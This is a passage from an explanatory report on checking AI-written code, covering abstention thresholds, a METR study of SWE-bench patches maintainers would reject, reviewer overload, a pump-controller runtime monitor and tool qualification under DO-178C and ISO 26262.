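For GPT-4o's results, with w at 43% and t at 22%, the system must withhold at least 27% of programs. Of 100 programs, 43 are wrong, and withholding 27 of the wrong ones leaves 16 wrong among the remaining 73, or 22%. The system actually withheld about 66%, because its score often ranked wrong programs above right ones. A team can use the formula before building anything to find the minimum number of outputs people would have to handle.

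Kotte also tested the effect of changing tasks, using question answering and extracting names from text, with a target error of 10%. When the threshold came from one dataset and the outputs from another, the error exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. A method that kept adjusting the threshold as results came in failed just as often. It received feedback only on the outputs it released, and Kotte proves that no method limited to such feedback can guarantee the target under arbitrary change unless it releases nothing. A monitor that also received the right answers for withheld outputs met the target in all 16 cases, by withholding outputs in uncertain cases. A pipeline that abstains should therefore audit some of the outputs it withholds as well as those it releases.

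### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

Tests and audits measure whether a program works, but maintainers also have other standards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* in March 2026. Four maintainers of three open-source Python projects reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of the patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

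The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches for the same benchmark, without being told who had written each patch. All 47 had been merged into the projects, yet the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR used that figure as its baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers as judges than with the tests.

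The maintainers gave three main reasons:

- The patch didn't fix the issue or contained a bug.
- It broke other code.
- Its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

Only the first two reasons make a patch plausible but wrong as defined here, so "half" isn't an escape rate and doesn't conflict with the earlier studies in which stronger tests rejected 8.5% to 20% of passing patches. The mix of reasons changed from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus. Acceptance hardly rose, but many attempts moved from failing the tests to failing on quality alone.

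METR lists several limitations. Unlike human developers, the models had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. The three projects supply only 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and newer models may do better. METR therefore doesn't present the result as a limit on what AI can do. For planning an audit, the 68% may be the most useful number, because it reflects how often competent reviewers reject work that other competent reviewers have approved.

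### Reviewers under load

The maintainers in that study were paid by the hour, with a bonus for careful reviews. Reviewers in a busy company work under different conditions. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling the number of merged code changes per engineer. By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of the changes.

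| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 (relative to before) |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it carefully, so these figures show less visible scrutiny but don't count missed faults. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) summarises earlier research in which reviewers had limited attention, and the size and spread of a change affected how well they found defects. In a developer survey, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 27% of respondents said they ran into subtly incorrect code about half the time or more. The paper also links the volume of AI-written changes to fatigue and shallow reviews.

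Even before AI, finding defects was only part of a reviewer's work. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study at Microsoft in which 15% of review comments pointed to a possible defect. A team can measure how many planted faults its own reviewers catch, as it does for the gate, and repeat the test in a busy week.

Another way to reduce the load is to let a model choose which outputs people read. How useful this is depends heavily on the false alarm rate. In Mahmud's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash missed none of the 114 faulty modules but rejected 13.2% of the correct ones. Applied to 8,920 accepted outputs, 100 of them wrong, those rates would produce 1,264 flags, of which about one in 13 would be real. Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5% of the faulty modules and rejected 1.8% of the correct ones, so it would raise about 255 flags, 97 of them real. An engineer can review 255 flags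 attentively, but may pay little attention to a flag that follows a dozen false alarms. Both calculations are optimistic, because wrong outputs that have already passed a gate are likely to be harder to spot than the faults in the benchmark.

### Where people add most

Human reviewers add more where the standard for judging an output isn't written down. They add little by looking for "80%" in a JSON file, because schema validation does this faster and more consistently.

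*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gives examples of such faults. One function scheduled aircraft maintenance only when a part had reached its limits on both flying hours and flights, although reaching either should be enough. Another divided an insurance premium by 365 even in leap years, although the convention is to use the actual number of days. Nothing in the code marks these choices as errors. AI reviewers caught between 0% and 100% of the faults, depending on the model and on how obscure the convention was. Each experiment used five functions, so the range matters more than any single percentage. The experiments didn't include human experts, but someone who schedules aircraft maintenance would presumably know the maintenance rule.

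Missing requirements are the clearest case, and looking for them in the requirement takes less work than looking in each output. For the pump, an engineer and the plant's owner could go through the equipment list and ask what should happen if each item fails. For LT1, they would ask about a reading of zero, a frozen reading and a reading that is too high. Asking about a reading of zero exposes fault 5 before a model has written any code.

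The owner then has to choose what the pump should do if LT1 fails, because no check could infer that preference from the original text. For an ordinary tank, the new clause might read, "If LT1 fails, the pump stops and an alarm sounds until an operator has checked the level." If the tank supplied fire sprinklers, the owner might prefer an overflow to an empty tank and keep the pump running.

The program also needs a way to recognise a failed sensor. Many industrial sensors send a current of 4 milliamps for an empty tank and 20 for a full one, so a broken wire, which gives 0, looks different from an empty tank. If the controller converts both readings to "0%", the program can't distinguish them. Once the clause is in the requirement, the pipeline can add a field to the schema, a failed-sensor scenario to the simulation and a test with an expected result. The owner makes the decision once,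 and automatic checks apply it to every later output.

People should also read changes whose consequences are serious or hard to undo, even if the estimated escape rate is low. At an escape rate of 0.1%, a pipeline that releases 5,000 outputs a year lets through about five wrong ones. That may be acceptable for the wording of alarm messages but not for the emergency stop. Under a simple rule, an engineer could review every change to the trip logic, but review alarm messages only when the random audit selects them.

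### Staged release and rollback

A staged release puts a new program on one pump first, then on a few, and then on all of them. This limits the damage from a fault that escaped, and the results of each stage can be used to estimate the problem rate with the same arithmetic as an audit. If a program completes 300 fills without a problem, the rate is probably below 1% per fill, as long as later fills take place under similar conditions.

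Rare conditions are unlikely to occur during the trial. If a level sensor fails once in ten years on average, a month-long trial on one pump has less than a 1% chance of including a failure. Fault 5 would almost certainly go undetected unless engineers deliberately unplugged the sensor.

Signals collected after release have a similar weakness, because they include only problems that someone noticed. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These findings are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the researchers caution that the measures miss some defects and incidents and give little indication of how easy the code will be to maintain.

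If a problem does appear, the team needs to be able to return to the previous version quickly, although this won't reverse any flooding that has already happened. Rolling back the pump's program can also be dangerous, because the corrected program stores the trip in the variable `tripped`, and loading another version may set that variable back to false. If the tank has tripped and then drained to 15%, this reset would restart the pump, which is fault 4 again. The controller should therefore keep the trip in memory that survives a reload, or start every newly loaded program in the tripped state.

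### Runtime monitors and an independent cutout

A runtime monitor is a small, separate program that watches the controller while it works and can overrule it. This one stops the pump if the reading changes faster than the water could:

```python
class Monitor:
    def __init__(self):
        self.last = None
        self.fault = False

    def allow(self, reading, requested):
        if self.last is not None and abs(reading - self.last) > 5:
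            self.fault = True      # the level can't move this fast
        self.last = reading
        return requested and not self.fault
```

If LT1 fails and its reading drops from 50% to zero in a fraction of a second, the monitor blocks the pump. The monitor has to store the fault, because otherwise the next reading of zero would match the last one and the pump would start a moment later.

A monitor is easier to check than the program it watches, because it has one simple task and stays the same when the model rewrites the controller. But this one would miss a sensor that was already dead when the controller started, since the reading would never jump. It also wouldn't detect a frozen reading, or that LT1 reports metres instead of percentages. In all these cases the monitor and the controller rely on the same sensor.

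The pump therefore also needs a high-level cutout that doesn't depend on LT1 or on any software. A float switch at 95% can cut the pump's power directly when the water lifts the float. It prevents an overflow whether the cause is a dead sensor, a wrong unit or an error in the controller's arithmetic. If the cutout used LT1's reading, it would miss the same faults as everything else, like the second check in the last row of the table above.

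The switch doesn't replace the other checks. It wouldn't detect fault 4, because a pump that restarts at 20% without a reset may never bring the water up to 95%. The switch can also stick, so someone has to test it regularly by lifting the float and confirming that the pump stops.

### How safety standards treat tools

The aviation and car industries had to decide how far to trust automatic tools long before language models wrote code. Their standards let engineers either show that a tool is trustworthy, which is called qualification, or verify its output.

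Aircraft software usually follows a standard called DO-178C. Under it, a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts a companion standard, DO-330, as a way to qualify tools (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017). A tool's qualification level, from 1 to 5, depends on how engineers use it and how much harm its errors could do. When the FAA maps older tool categories to these levels, tools that produce the most critical software go to level 1, and tools that only check software go to level 4 or 5.

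A large language model would be hard to qualify at level 1 because its developers would have to set out requirements and show that the model meets them, and nobody can list in advance what it should write for every prompt. A team would more realistically treat the model as an unqualified tool and verify everything it produces.

An automatic check also needs qualification as a tool if it replaces a verification step that people would otherwise perform and nobody verifies its results. The Forum for Aeronautical Software (FAS), which answers industry questions about these standards, confirms that DO-330 also covers tools used to build or verify another tool at levels 1 to 4, unless someone verifies their output.

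ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, uses a different method to reach a similar result. Engineers first ask whether an error in the tool could introduce a fault into a safety-related part of the vehicle, or hide one. They then estimate how likely other steps are to prevent or detect such an error. If they can justify high confidence in detection, the tool needs no qualification. For a language model, they would have to justify that confidence with measurements like those above, including how often later checks miss faults the model actually makes.

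Both approaches assume the tool hasn't changed since engineers assessed it. For tools qualified under the previous version of the aviation standard, the FAA asks for an impact analysis whenever the tool or its operating environment changes. The equivalent for a pipeline is to treat each new model version or prompt as a changed tool, rerun the planted faults before release, and start a new count of audited outputs.
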